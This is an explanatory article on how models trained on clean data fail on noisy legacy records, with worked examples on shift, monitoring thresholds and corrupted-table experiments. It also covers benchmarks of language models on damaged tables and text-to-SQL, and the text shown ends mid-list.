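# When models trained on clean data meet noisy legacy records, and how monitoring with review thresholds catches the damage

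## How noisy records change what a model sees

A machine-learning model is a program that uses past examples to derive a rule for turning inputs into answers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the known answers in a large set of examples as closely as possible. Developers then test the model on examples they held back and count its mistakes. After deployment, the model receives records whose answers nobody knows yet, such as loan applications, patient charts or scanned letters. The test score is a good guide to the model's performance on these new records as long as they resemble the test records.

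Old or badly kept records often don't resemble the data a model was trained on. Developers mostly train and test models on curated data, which people have checked, completed and put into a consistent format. In use, the same model may receive legacy input, such as a scanned page, a row migrated from an older database, or a free-text form. Such input seldom stops the software or triggers an error message. The model returns an answer in its usual form, but it is wrong more often than it was in testing.

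### What curated data leaves out

The simplest defect is a missing field, which software can detect and count. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) measures this defect as completeness, the share of input fields that hold a real value. A table of four records with three input columns has twelve fields, so two blanks give it a completeness of 10/12.

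Placeholder values are harder to find because they look like data. *Cleaning Disguised Missing Data* (Hua and Pei, 2007) describes a web form that defaults to "male", so everyone who skips the question is recorded as a man, and registration forms on which people who want to keep their birthday private pick 1 January. Hua and Pei also examined a well-known table of 768 diabetes tests, which many machine-learning studies had treated as complete. In that table, insulin was 0 in 374 records, skin-fold thickness in 227, blood pressure in 35 and body-mass index in 11. No living patient has a blood pressure of 0, so the zeros almost certainly stand for tests that nobody carried out.

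Hua and Pei's method for finding such values assumes that people skip a field more or less at random. Records that share a placeholder should then look like a random sample of the whole table, while records that share a genuine value should resemble one another in other ways too. For blood pressure, the method picked out 0 but not 70, a healthy reading that occurs more often. However, when Hua and Pei planted an ordinary-looking placeholder in another medical table, the method ranked it as the top suspect only once the placeholder had replaced the true value in 8% of the records.

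A "no" can also be a placeholder for missing information. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, worked with a regional healthcare provider whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19. Public health figures put the true share among adults in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium without the provider being told. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump even though no patient's health had changed.

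Other defects leave a value in the field but spoil what it tells the model. One thing may have several codes: Budach and colleagues give the example of a city column that holds "New York", "NYC" and "NY", which a simple model treats as three unrelated places. Or the value is simply wrong, through a typing slip, a faulty sensor or a misread scan. (How much each kind of noise costs is a matter for experiment, and Budach and colleagues corrupted clean tables on purpose to find out.)

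Merging two systems can also change what a field means. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) points out that "hypertension" in medical studies sometimes means a reading of at least 140/90 in a patient who takes no blood-pressure drugs, and sometimes means that the patient takes them. If one column combines both kinds of record, every entry is correct by the rule of its original system, so checking each field on its own would find nothing to correct.

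Curating a test set can make it unlike the records in use. Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, mentions collections of handwritten characters whose compilers discard any they cannot read. Some letters are written illegibly more often than others, so the cleaned collection has too few examples of those letters, and the ones it has are easy to read.

### Distribution shift, and why noise is an awkward case of it

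Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. If X is the input and Y is the answer, P(X) is how common each kind of input is, P(Y | X) is how likely each answer is for a given input, and their product, P(X, Y), describes the data as a whole. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, count any difference in P(X, Y) between training and use as a shift. They also found the same idea under half a dozen names, which matters when searching the literature. The standard kinds of shift differ in which part of P(X, Y) changes.

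- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime pictures and has to work at night.
- **Label shift:** P(Y) changes, while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. A disease becomes more common in winter, say, with unchanged symptoms.
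- **Concept shift:** P(Y | X) changes and P(X) stays the same. If a bank starts to count a loan as defaulted after 60 days without payment instead of 90, identical applicants acquire different answers.

Concept shift is the most troublesome of these because it changes P(Y | X), which is what a model estimates. Covariate shift is milder because the relation the model learned still holds, and a model flexible enough to have captured it may need no change.

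At first sight noisy records belong with the mild kind. The applicants are the same people and will repay or default exactly as before; only the inputs look different. But the model never receives the true value x. It receives a recorded value z, and the relation between z and the answer depends on how the recording went wrong:

P(y | z) = Σₓ P(y | x) · P(x | z)

The sum runs over every true value x that could lie behind the recorded z. The formula assumes that, once x is known, the recording error is unrelated to the answer. The first factor describes the world and stays the same. The second is the share of records showing z whose true value is x. It changes whenever the record-keeping changes, so P(y | z) changes too. Storkey calls this domain shift and describes it as a change in the measurement system, such as inflation or altered units.

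In an invented example, a bank runs its default model on 10,000 loan records. In 100 of them, the applicant truly has no income, and 80% of these applicants default, as the model learned from curated data. In another 500, the income is unknown and an old system recorded it as 0. Only 10% of these applicants default. Of the 600 records with an income of 0, 130, or about 22%, therefore end in default. The model still predicts an 80% risk for all of them, because a zero in its training data always meant no income.

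Both parts of the distribution have changed here, since zeros have also gone from 1% of the records to 6%. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set that combination aside because they considered it rare and too hard to solve. That may be fair for shifts of unknown origin, but noisy records routinely produce the combination, and knowing how the noise arose can make it tractable. Zhou and colleagues prove that if each record has a flag for every missing field, the problem reduces to covariate shift, provided the gaps occur at random or depend only on fields that are always filled in. Without flags, it is neither covariate shift nor label shift. In the loan case, an "income known" column would separate the 100 zeros from the 500, and each group would have a steady default rate.

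A flag helps only a model that has learned how to use it, and a model trained on data without gaps has had no flags to learn from. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind current chatbots, show a similar pattern. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) compared two ways of helping them answer questions from tables with missing values and inconsistent formats. Marking the relevant errors changed accuracy by small and uncertain amounts. Providing a table with the errors already repaired improved accuracy much more when the models could use code.

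### Lost information and mismatch

When a model performs worse on noisy records, part of the loss comes from information the records no longer hold, which no model can recover from the records alone. The rest comes from mismatch, where the model applies a rule suited to clean records to noisy ones. A model trained on similar noise could have avoided this second loss. Evaluators can separate the two losses by comparing three results: the clean-trained model's performance on clean records, its performance on noisy records, and the best possible model's performance on noisy records.

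In the example of the 600 zeros, suppose that the income field alone determines the prediction. With correct data, the model would predict default for the 100 applicants without income and no default for the other 500. It would make 20 errors in the first group and 50 in the second, for a total of 70. With the zeros, it predicts default for all 600 and makes 470 errors. A model trained on the old system's records, in which most applicants with a zero did not default, would predict no default for all 600 and make 130 errors. Of the 400 errors that the zeros add, 60 therefore come from lost information and 340 from the mismatch between the clean training data and the old records.

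The mismatch can be far worse than that. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a number from two inputs, but in use the system always records the first input as 0. Suppose the second input equals −3 times the first plus random noise, and the answer equals 3 times the first input plus the second plus separate random noise, where the first input and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The model's average squared error is then 1 on clean data and 10 on the damaged records, while always guessing the average answer would give an error of 2. The error grows because the first input normally cancels most of the second in the model's prediction, and a constant 0 cancels nothing. Retraining on damaged records cuts the weight on the second input from 1 to 0.1 and lowers the error to 1.9. Of the original increase of 9, lost information therefore accounts for 0.9 and mismatch for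 8.1. With other constants, the model can do worse than guessing the average by an arbitrarily large factor.

Zhou and colleagues also show that this kind of mismatch can be repaired without new outcome labels, the correct answers that often arrive long after the prediction. For linear models, one can compare how often each column is nonzero in the old and new data and adjust the weights accordingly. The proof assumes that values go missing completely at random, which is a strong assumption for real archives. For example, people who get vaccinated at a pharmacy may well differ from those who go to a hospital.

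A medical prediction simulation by Luijken and colleagues provides a second measurement of the split. They fitted a risk model with a single input to fairly precise measurements and then gave it less precise ones. On average, AUROC fell from 0.745 to 0.655. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, also worsened. The calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower when the stated probabilities are too extreme, dropped to 0.38.

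Models fitted to the less precise measurements from the start also had an AUROC of 0.655, with a slope of 1. The ranking therefore worsened only because the measurements carried less information, and mismatch harmed only the probabilities. This is specific to models with one input, which rank patients in the order of their measurements. With several inputs, mismatch can also make the relative weights wrong and so worsen the ranking. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. In the simulation, it worsened about equally from the two causes, rising from 0.204 to 0.230 through lost information and then to 0.257 through mismatch.

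Luijken and colleagues advise developers to build models from measurements made the way the eventual users will make them, even if better ones are available, because a model trained on more precise measurements than the clinic provides will be overconfident there. Pretrained models have the same problem because of the data their developers trained them on. TabPFN v2, a model for tables that works on new data without further training, learned from simulated tables with few missing values. *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) therefore describes a medical dataset with 15% missing values as a "prior mismatch problem" as well as a data quality problem.

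### The parts of a monitoring system

Training on realistic noise helps only with noise that the developers foresaw. The next database migration may bring another kind, and so organisations also need to watch the model in use. A monitoring system has five parts, which come into play in this order:

1. A baseline benchmark, meaning a measurement of performance, taken under stated conditions, against which people compare later performance.
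2. A signal, which is a figure that the organisation computes again and again on live data. It may be accuracy, once outcomes are known, or something about the inputs, such as the share of zeros in a column or the population stability index, a measure of change that banks use.
3. A degradation threshold: the size of a fall in performance, or of a change in the data, at which a set action must follow.
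4. A reviewer, who finds out what happened.
5. An action, such as repairing the records, retraining the model, passing the cases to staff or switching the model off.

Few organisations seem to have all five in good order. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025. Participants asked whether anyone had established baselines and called for "deviation thresholds" to trigger corrective action or review. One found it unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. The report also notes that outcome labels are often late, costly or unavailable.

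In record-level review, a person checks a single record or output because it looks doubtful. In model-level review, people examine the whole model or its data feed because a monitored figure crossed a threshold.

The choice of measure matters a great deal, as the loan case shows. Among the 500 applicants with unknown income, errors rise from 50 to 450. Those 400 extra errors lower accuracy across all 10,000 records by 4 percentage points, so a bank that had set its alarm threshold at a 5-point drop would get no alarm. The same errors affect other measures differently. Sensitivity is the share of defaulters that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-defaulters that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged applicants who default. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is low if either of them is low. Suppose that 950 of the other 9,500 applicants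 default, and that the model flags 570 of them along with 380 people who repay.

| Measure | Correct incomes | Zeros for unknown income |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.9% | 87.9% |
| Sensitivity | 57.0% | 62.0% |
| Specificity | 95.8% | 90.8% |
| Precision | 60.0% | 42.8% |
| F1 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy on the records showing zero | 88.3% | 21.7% |

Sensitivity goes up, because a model that flags all 500 catches the 50 defaulters among them, so anyone who watched only sensitivity would think the model had improved. AUROC can also be misleading. When Luijken and colleagues added a constant to every measurement at deployment, as a change of instrument might, AUROC stayed the same, although the model now overestimated everyone's risk.

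The bottom row exposes the fault, but computing it requires someone to have thought of checking that group, as well as loan outcomes, which take months or years. The share of zero incomes is available the same day, and it has risen from 1% to 6%. That rise alone doesn't prove there is a fault. If the bank had just begun lending to students, the rise might be genuine and the predictions sound. An alert would then be a false alarm, meaning that a threshold was crossed when performance had not fallen in any way that matters.

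Tightening the accuracy threshold to 3 points would also catch the fault, but it would work well only with enough outcomes. Chance alone typically moves accuracy by about 0.3 points with 10,000 outcomes. With 100, it moves accuracy by nearly 3 points, so the threshold would set off a false alarm every few checks.

A clerk who telephones an applicant can recover an income missing from the record, which retraining cannot do. But many organisations send cases to human reviewers only when the model's stated confidence is low, and the model gives these applicants an 80% chance of default, as confidently as it does for those who truly have no income. Under such a rule, all 500 could go unreviewed. Model-level review is more likely to find the cause, since someone who looks at the data feed will notice that the new zeros all come from one old system.

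## Clean tables corrupted on purpose: which kinds of noise do the most damage

The harm noise does to a model is hard to measure in real archives, because nobody knows for certain what the damaged entries should have been and an old table usually has several defects at once. Researchers therefore often take a clean table, damage it in one known way and run the same model on both versions, so that any fall in the score comes from the damage. Budach and colleagues, at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany, did this in 2022 with fifteen standard machine-learning algorithms. *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to nineteen.

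### Six ways to damage a table

The 2022 experiments used nine public datasets, three each for classification, regression and clustering. A classification model picks a category, such as whether a borrower will repay. A regression model predicts a number, such as the price of a used car, and a clustering model sorts records into groups without having seen any correct answers. The classification data covered 1,000 loans that a German bank made between 1973 and 1975, 7,032 customers of a fictional phone company, and 1,473 women in an Indonesian survey on contraception. Budach and colleagues ran five algorithms on each task. The simplest were linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, and the most complex were neural networks.

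They damaged the data along six dimensions: missing values, several codes for one thing, wrong input values, wrong answers, duplicate records, and an uneven balance between the categories. Completeness, the share of input fields that hold a real value, measures the first of these. Consistency measures the mixed codes:

consistency of a column = 1 − (fewest changes that would leave one code per thing) / (records)

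Suppose ten customers live in the same city, and five records list it as "New York", three as "NYC" and two as "NY". Someone would have to change five entries to make them all agree, so the column's consistency is 0.5. If all ten records had "NYC", the column would score a perfect 1, even if the training data contained only "New York". This is a weakness in the measure, because a database migration may well recode a whole column at once into values that weren't in the training data.

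To create wrong input values, Budach and colleagues swapped categories at random and added random noise to numbers. A numeric column has an accuracy of 0.5 when its entries are off by an average of half the column's mean. If the mean age in a table is 40, that is an average error of 20 years.

They trained each classification and regression model on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest, in three scenarios: with damage to the training data, to the test data, or to both. They raised the damage in small steps and repeated every run five times with different random draws. (Clustering has no separate training data, so the scenarios don't apply to it.)

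Training on clean data and testing on damaged data comes closest to using a clean-trained model on legacy records. The table shows the classifiers' results in this setup. F1 is averaged over the categories, and the majority-class baseline gives every record the most common answer.

| Damage to the test data | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Missing values | Fast fall in F1, ending below the majority-class baseline |
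| Wrong input values | Steady fall, mostly staying above the baseline; F1 about 10% lower for linear models at an accuracy of 0.5 |
| Several codes for one thing | Slight, slow fall |
| Duplicate records | Almost none |
| Changed balance between categories | Little when the categories became more even, otherwise dependent on the dataset |
| Wrong answers | Measured F1 up to about 10% too low when 20% of the answers were wrong |

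Unlike the other rows, the last row covers wrong answers in the test data, which distort the measurement of a model's performance without changing the model. When 40% of the answers in the phone company's test data were wrong, the models appeared to do worse than the baseline, although they were much better. A baseline benchmark taken from an old archive carries the same risk.

A model has to do more than lose information to fall below the majority-class baseline. Suppose 70% of a phone company's customers stay and 30% leave. Predicting "stays" for everyone gives an F1 of 0.82 for the customers who stay and 0 for those who leave, which averages 0.41. A model that had lost all its information and predicted "stays" for a random 70% of customers would average 0.50. To get below 0.41, it has to do something worse, such as predicting that everyone leaves, which averages 0.23. So besides hiding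 information, the blanks in the test data seem to have pushed the predictions towards a wrong answer.

### Why blanks did more harm than wrong values

The push comes from how the missing values were encoded, at least for linear models. Budach and colleagues replaced each missing value with a placeholder outside the column's normal range, and a model trained on complete data treats this as a real measurement, like the zero incomes in the loan example. Suppose a linear model adds 2,000 dollars to the predicted price of a house for every square metre, and the size of a 150-square-metre house is missing. A placeholder of −1 makes the prediction 302,000 dollars too low, and −1,000 makes it 2.3 million dollars too low. Filling the gap with an average size of 120 square metres would reduce the error to 60,000 dollars.

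A decision tree is less sensitive to the placeholder's size. It sorts records by questions such as "is the house smaller than 80 square metres?", so −1 and −1,000 usually lead down the same branch. The regression results fit this explanation. Missing values only in the test data hurt the linear models most, and random forests, which average the predictions of many trees, generally lost performance most slowly.

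Mixed codes do less harm because software usually gives each category, such as a city, its own yes-or-no column. If a record says "NYC" and that code wasn't in the training data, every city column gets a "no". The model loses the information about the city but still has the customer's age, contract and monthly bill, so the prediction doesn't shift far in one direction.

The finding that missing values do the most damage depends partly on the placeholders used to fill the gaps. Budach and colleagues acknowledge that −1 and −1,000 might lead to different results. An organisation that fills gaps with averages would probably see a smaller loss than they measured, and one whose old system writes 99999 for "unknown" could easily see a larger one. Their quality scores are also hard to compare. A completeness of 0.5 means half the information is missing, but at a consistency of 0.5 all of it may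 be recoverable with a list of abbreviations.

Filling gaps only at the point of use also affects performance, because the model then receives data cleaned differently from its training data. *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines* (2025) examined this effect using more than 6,000 regression models. The mismatch had a meaningful effect on performance, but sometimes it improved the test results. An organisation that changes its cleaning steps therefore has to measure the model's performance again, since it could get worse or better.

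Budach and colleagues conclude that people who build classifiers can often skip unifying codes, but this may not hold for newer kinds of model. In *Out in the Wild*, Papastergios and Gounaris (2025) gave imperfect data to a tabular foundation model, a pretrained model that makes predictions from example records supplied along with the new ones. Cleaning those examples could help, especially when the errors were in categorical values.

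### Training on noisy data

Missing values generally did less damage when Budach and colleagues added them to both the training and test data than when they added them only to the test data. An algorithm trained on records with placeholders can learn what a placeholder means, which removes much of the mismatch between the two sets but doesn't restore the missing information. For film ratings and car prices, gaps in both sets did more damage than gaps in the training data alone, presumably because the test records then contained less information.

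Classifiers' performance on clean test data did not fall significantly when fewer than 40% of the training values were missing. Budach and colleagues suggest that developers who don't know how missing values will be filled in after deployment could even leave gaps in the training data on purpose to make a model more robust. Wrong labels in the training data were also tolerable up to a point. With 20% of them wrong, most classifiers lost no more than 10% in F1.

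Noise in a model's training data does much less damage than noise in the records it is later used on. The algorithm fits one rule to thousands of training records, so random errors in them partly cancel out, whereas an error in a new record directly affects the prediction for that record.

*On the Effects of Low-Quality Training Data on Information Extraction*, a 2015 paper on clinical reports, describes earlier research on the subject as extremely scarce and mentions one study with contradictory results. In that study, training on data with errors improved the predictions of linear regression but worsened those of neural networks.

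Kreek and Apostolova (2018), in *Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies*, studied a problem many companies face, where archived documents are messier than the ones the model will read in future. They went through old industrial text records with people who knew the business. Some documents had lost their endings during export. Others contained long passages irrelevant to the task, or existed in several copies with conflicting labels, as when one accident report covers several injured people.

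Kreek and Apostolova then reproduced these faults in three collections of documents: about 19,000 newsgroup messages, a million Yelp reviews, and 115,000 texts from five sources. At a noise level of 50%, they removed half the text from half the training documents and mixed irrelevant text into half. They also changed half the labels at random in half the categories, and added copies of documents with random labels. They trained three kinds of classifier on the noisy documents and tested them both on clean documents set aside for testing and by cross-validation, which means training on one part of the noisy archive and testing on another.

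The classifiers scored higher on the clean documents every time, by 25% on average at a noise level of 50% and by 11% at a level of 25%. Much of this gap must come from the test labels. With categories of equal size, the label changes alone make about a quarter of the labels wrong, so even a perfect classifier would score only about 75% in cross-validation. A company that tested a model on such an archive might reject it even if it would have worked well on new documents.

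In one of Kreek and Apostolova's tests, noise sharply reduced accuracy on clean documents, although they say it had barely any effect. For one kind of neural network, raising the noise from zero to 50% lowered accuracy by about 31 percentage points on the newsgroup collection, compared with 3 points on the Yelp reviews and roughly half a point on the five-source collection. The newsgroup collection was much smaller than the other two, and a small archive may not have enough good records for the errors to cancel out.

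### Gaps that have a cause

Budach and colleagues chose at random which values to delete. Statisticians call such values "missing completely at random", meaning that every record has the same chance of a gap. Real gaps often have a cause. If a clinic weighs only patients over 60, whether a weight is missing depends on another field in the record, the patient's age. This is confusingly called "missing at random". If heavy patients refuse to be weighed, the gap depends on the missing value itself, and the term is "missing not at random".

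Which repairs are safe depends on why the values are missing. When values are missing completely at random, the remaining records are a fair sample, so an analyst can drop the incomplete ones. With the clinic's age rule, dropping them would leave only patients over 60, but the analyst can see the ages and adjust for them. When heavy patients avoid the scales, the average weight of the remaining patients is too low, and the analyst can't tell this from the table. Someone has to learn how the clinic collected the data or recover some of the missing weights.

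The reason a value is missing can also make the gap informative. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop a complication. Doctors order a certain blood test when they are worried, so 90 of those 100 patients have a result, compared with 310 of the other 900. The complication therefore develops in 22.5% of the 400 patients with a result but only 1.7% of the 600 without one. A model trained on these records will correctly learn that a missing result means low risk.

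Now a database migration loses half of the 400 results at random. The 200 patients affected still have a 22.5% risk, but the model receives a blank and, if it has little other information, predicts a 1.7% risk. Training on data with many gaps didn't prevent this error, because doctors' decisions caused those gaps and a software fault caused the new ones. The benefit of incomplete training data in the 2022 experiments is therefore something of a best case, since the training and test data had the same kind of random gaps.

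*QuAIL* (2026) tests a method for handling unreliable columns on 50 datasets, with both random errors and errors that depend on the value itself. The method gives a neural network an estimate of each column's reliability and uses it to limit how far training can change the network's use of that column. On average it beat ordinary neural networks under both kinds of error, and it held up especially well when data were scarce or the errors systematic. However, an organisation with a poorly documented archive may not have the reliability estimates the method needs.

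### Language models and damaged tables

A large language model that answers questions about a table could in principle avoid many of these problems. Even without having trained on that table, it can recognise that "NYC" is New York and that nobody is 999 years old. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether models do this. Twelve data-science experts collected 27 clean public tables on subjects from taxi rides to nurses' pay, and wrote 53 tasks, each a question with a single correct answer.

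Other experts then wrote 260 small programs that damage the tables in one of five ways:

- Missing data, such as an empty distance field.
- Bad values, such as −1, 9999 or "TEST".
- Outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220.
- Inconsistent formatting, such as "22 lbs" in one row and "weight = 22" in another.
- Inconsistent logic, such as a taxi ride that ends before it starts.

Each program changes at least one cell or row and at most 10% of the rows. It always changes something that affects the answer, so a model that calculates without checking the data will get the question wrong. Gu and colleagues varied the size of the tables, which produced 2,980 table-question pairs.

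The benchmark computes the correct answer from a recovered table rather than the original. Each program produces this table along with the damaged one, and it shows what a careful analyst could have recovered from the damaged data. Suppose three taxi rides of 5.3, 8.2 and 7.0 miles cost $18.50, $25.00 and $28.75, and the question asks for the average of the rides' fares per mile. In the original table it is $3.55. If the last fare becomes −1, a calculation that treats the −1 as a real fare gives $2.13. No one could work out the true fare from the rest of the table, so the recovered table leaves that ride out, and the correct answer is $3.27. If other columns allow a repair, as when someone's body-mass index is missing but their height and weight are there, the recovered table contains the repaired value.

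Gu and colleagues tested nine models on a subset of 313 tables, both with and without the ability to run Python code. Code made an enormous difference on clean tables. The score of GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, rose from 17% to 98%. On damaged tables, code helped much less. These are the scores with code for five of the models, as percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Model | Clean | Missing data | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
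|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 39.6 | 47.2 | 64.6 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.2 | 35.8 | 41.5 | 31.2 | 54.7 | 25.0 |

The 59-point drop that the paper's introduction highlights for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, is for inconsistent logic alone. Across all five kinds of damage, o4-mini averaged about 62%. The score for each kind is based on only about 50 tables, so a score near 50% could easily be 7 points too high or too low by chance. The gap between the formatting and logic scores is far too large to be explained by chance, and it appears in all five models.

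Formatting is the mildest problem for most of these models, much as mixed codes were for the classifiers, probably because the information is still there in both cases. Anyone reading the cell can spot "22 lbs", but finding a contradiction requires comparing two cells that each look fine, so a short program that checks one column at a time will miss it.

Gu and colleagues also found that models using code tend to fall back on generic routines, such as deleting every row with a blank, without working out what is wrong. Consistent with this, o4-mini answered correctly 68% of the time when the right repair was to drop a row, but only 45% when it had to work out a value from other cells. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 67% and 31%. Some errors had little to do with the damage. In one case o4-mini's code computed the right average number of nurses per state, 52,786, but the model then redid the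 calculation in its written reasoning and submitted 51,738.

These scores don't estimate how often a language model goes wrong on ordinary office data, because the benchmark is harder than everyday work in some ways and easier in others. It is harder because the experts were asked for tasks that leading models would get wrong once the data was damaged, and because every alteration affects the answer, whereas many errors in a real table have no bearing on the question. It is easier because each table had only one kind of damage, and because the prompt warned the models about all five kinds and told them to repair or discard bad entries, which few users would think to do. The benchmark also counts dropping incomplete rows as correct whenever no repair is possible. In a real archive, dropping those rows could bias the answer, for example if long taxi rides were missing their distances more often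 than short ones.

A benchmark's treatment of blanks can change its results considerably. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, removed one relevant cell from each table and computed the expected answer as if the missing value were 0. Counting a blank as 0 doesn't change a sum, but it can change an average. The average of 10, 20 and a blank is 15 if one skips the blank and 10 if one counts it as 0, so a model that sensibly skipped it could lose the point. In the same tests, a small version of the Qwen2.5 model seemed to get better at looking up values when some were missing, rising from 29% to 43%, probably because the grader accepted a refusal to answer as correct.

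Wolff and Hulsebos also checked whether the models mentioned the corrupted data, which matters more to a user than a few points of accuracy. The two small models they tested for this pointed out a missing value in 44% to 60% of their answers, but mentioned duplicate rows in only 6% to 27%.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are considerably stronger. The October 2026 paper *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* reports results for five newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on the same 313 tables. In its method, a model checks the table for errors five times before answering, with the rows shuffled each time. This raised accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with an ordinary agent that can run code. The model that gained 18.5 points can't have started above 81.5%, so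 at least one 2026 model still failed on a good share of the tables as an ordinary agent. Several of the five are small, cheap versions, and the best models of 2026 probably make fewer such errors.

Checks during the work also help on longer tasks. *Fail Loudly* (2026) measured how often data-analysis agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash make silent errors, meaning they deliver a wrong result without any warning. An existing agent, DS-STAR, made such errors in 41.8% of the substantive results it delivered. A new system, also called RADAR but unrelated to the benchmark, inspects the source data and checks each transformation, which reduced the rate to 28.1%. Errors in transforming the data fell most, from 12.4% to 3.7%.

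## Questions put to company databases: high public scores and low private ones

In the tests on damaged tables, the model received only the table that contained the answer. A company's database may have hundreds of tables, and the person with a question often doesn't know which ones to look in. Text-to-SQL systems do that search for the user. A language model translates a question typed in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases, and the database runs the query.

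The best of these systems answer most questions correctly on public test databases, but they have answered only about one in ten correctly on copies of private company databases. The questions in the private tests are also much harder, so messy company data does not explain the whole difference.

### How execution accuracy works

Each test question has a reference query that people have written or checked. The evaluator runs the reference query and the model's query on the same database and compares the results. A match scores 1, anything else scores 0, and execution accuracy is the average. Suppose the question is how many loans the Leeds branch made in May, and the reference query returns 212. A model's query that also returns 212 scores 1, even if it is worded quite differently. A query that counts applications instead of loans and returns 240 scores 0, as does one that fails to run.

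The score can be too high or too low. If the test database holds only loans from Leeds, a query that leaves out the branch still returns 212. A request for "a list of customers" could reasonably produce names, ID numbers or both, but a strict comparison accepts only the columns in the reference. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows several reference queries per question and offers a looser comparison that tolerates missing or extra columns. Published evaluation scripts handle these cases differently, so small differences between their scores mean little.

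### From Spider to BEAVER

The best-known benchmarks have grown steadily larger and harder. *BEAVER* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares them on several measures. A join combines two tables by matching values in a column of each, and a token is a word or part of a word.

| Benchmark | Tables per database | Columns per database | Joins per query | Tokens per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 5.1 | 25.7 | 0.6 | 22.0 |
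| BIRD | 6.8 | 72.5 | 0.9 | 37.3 |
| Spider 2.0 | 52.6 | 803.6 | 2.4 | 144.5 |
| BEAVER | 101.5 | 869.4 | 5.7 | 316.7 |

The benchmarks Spider (2018) and BIRD (2023) use public databases with mostly readable table and column names. Spider 2.0 uses databases from real data applications, many with over 1,000 columns. According to XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 86.6% of the tasks in the original Spider and 10.1% in Spider 2.0.

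Scores have risen a great deal since then. On BIRD, a Google system called Gemini-SQL2 reached 80.04% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. On Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0 with 547 questions, the best system had reached 90.31% by the end of May 2026. GPT-4o's score of 10.1% came from a different, earlier set of 632 workflow problems, which XLANG Lab withdrew in May 2025, whereas Spider 2.0-Snow comes with well-prepared documentation of its databases. But GPT-4o scored only 13% on Spider 2.0-Snow too, so systems have improved.

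It is harder to tell how close 90% is to a perfect score. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the examples they checked in BIRD and 62.8% of those in Spider 2.0-Snow. Correcting the BIRD examples moved some systems by up to nine places in the ranking. Jin and colleagues note that only 121 of the 547 Spider 2.0-Snow questions have public reference queries. The error rate for the rest may differ, but if it is similar, a system that scores 90% is probably reproducing some of the faulty answers. XLANG Lab published the expected answers in December 2024 so that developers could test their own systems, but developers can also tune their systems to those answers.

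BEAVER, first published in 2024 and since extended, draws on three private data warehouses, large databases that collect an organisation's records for analysis. One holds a university's records on courses, staff and buildings, another is used to run a research laboratory's computer cluster, and the third is part of a residential facility's housing software. Chen and colleagues obtained 254 usable queries from one month of query logs and reports. They produced another 8,874 by recombining patterns from the real ones. GPT-5.2 wrote the drafts and experts checked them.

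The best method tested was ReFoRCE, an agent that explores the columns, writes several candidate queries and takes a majority vote. It scored 10.8% with GPT-5.2 and 11.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Spider 2.0-Snow, it had scored 62.9% with an older OpenAI model. The synthetic queries don't seem to explain the low scores, since ReFoRCE averaged 8.2% on the real queries and 9.5% on the synthetic ones across seven models.

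Later papers have not changed the figure much. In *Beyond the Harness* (August 2026), Gwimm and Eisenach of Amazon gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 past queries and reference cards for each table. It answered 27 of 300 BEAVER questions correctly (9.00%), compared with 19 (6.33%) for their baseline, a difference that chance could explain. *NIFT-SQL* (November 2026) still cites 10.8% as the best result. None of these results comes from the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

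### A question about the Stata building

One BEAVER question asks about the ten departments that teach the most in one school of the university, and about the larger rooms in the "Stata building" and the subjects taught there. To answer it, a model has to do the following:

1. Find the five relevant tables among the 97 in the university's warehouse.
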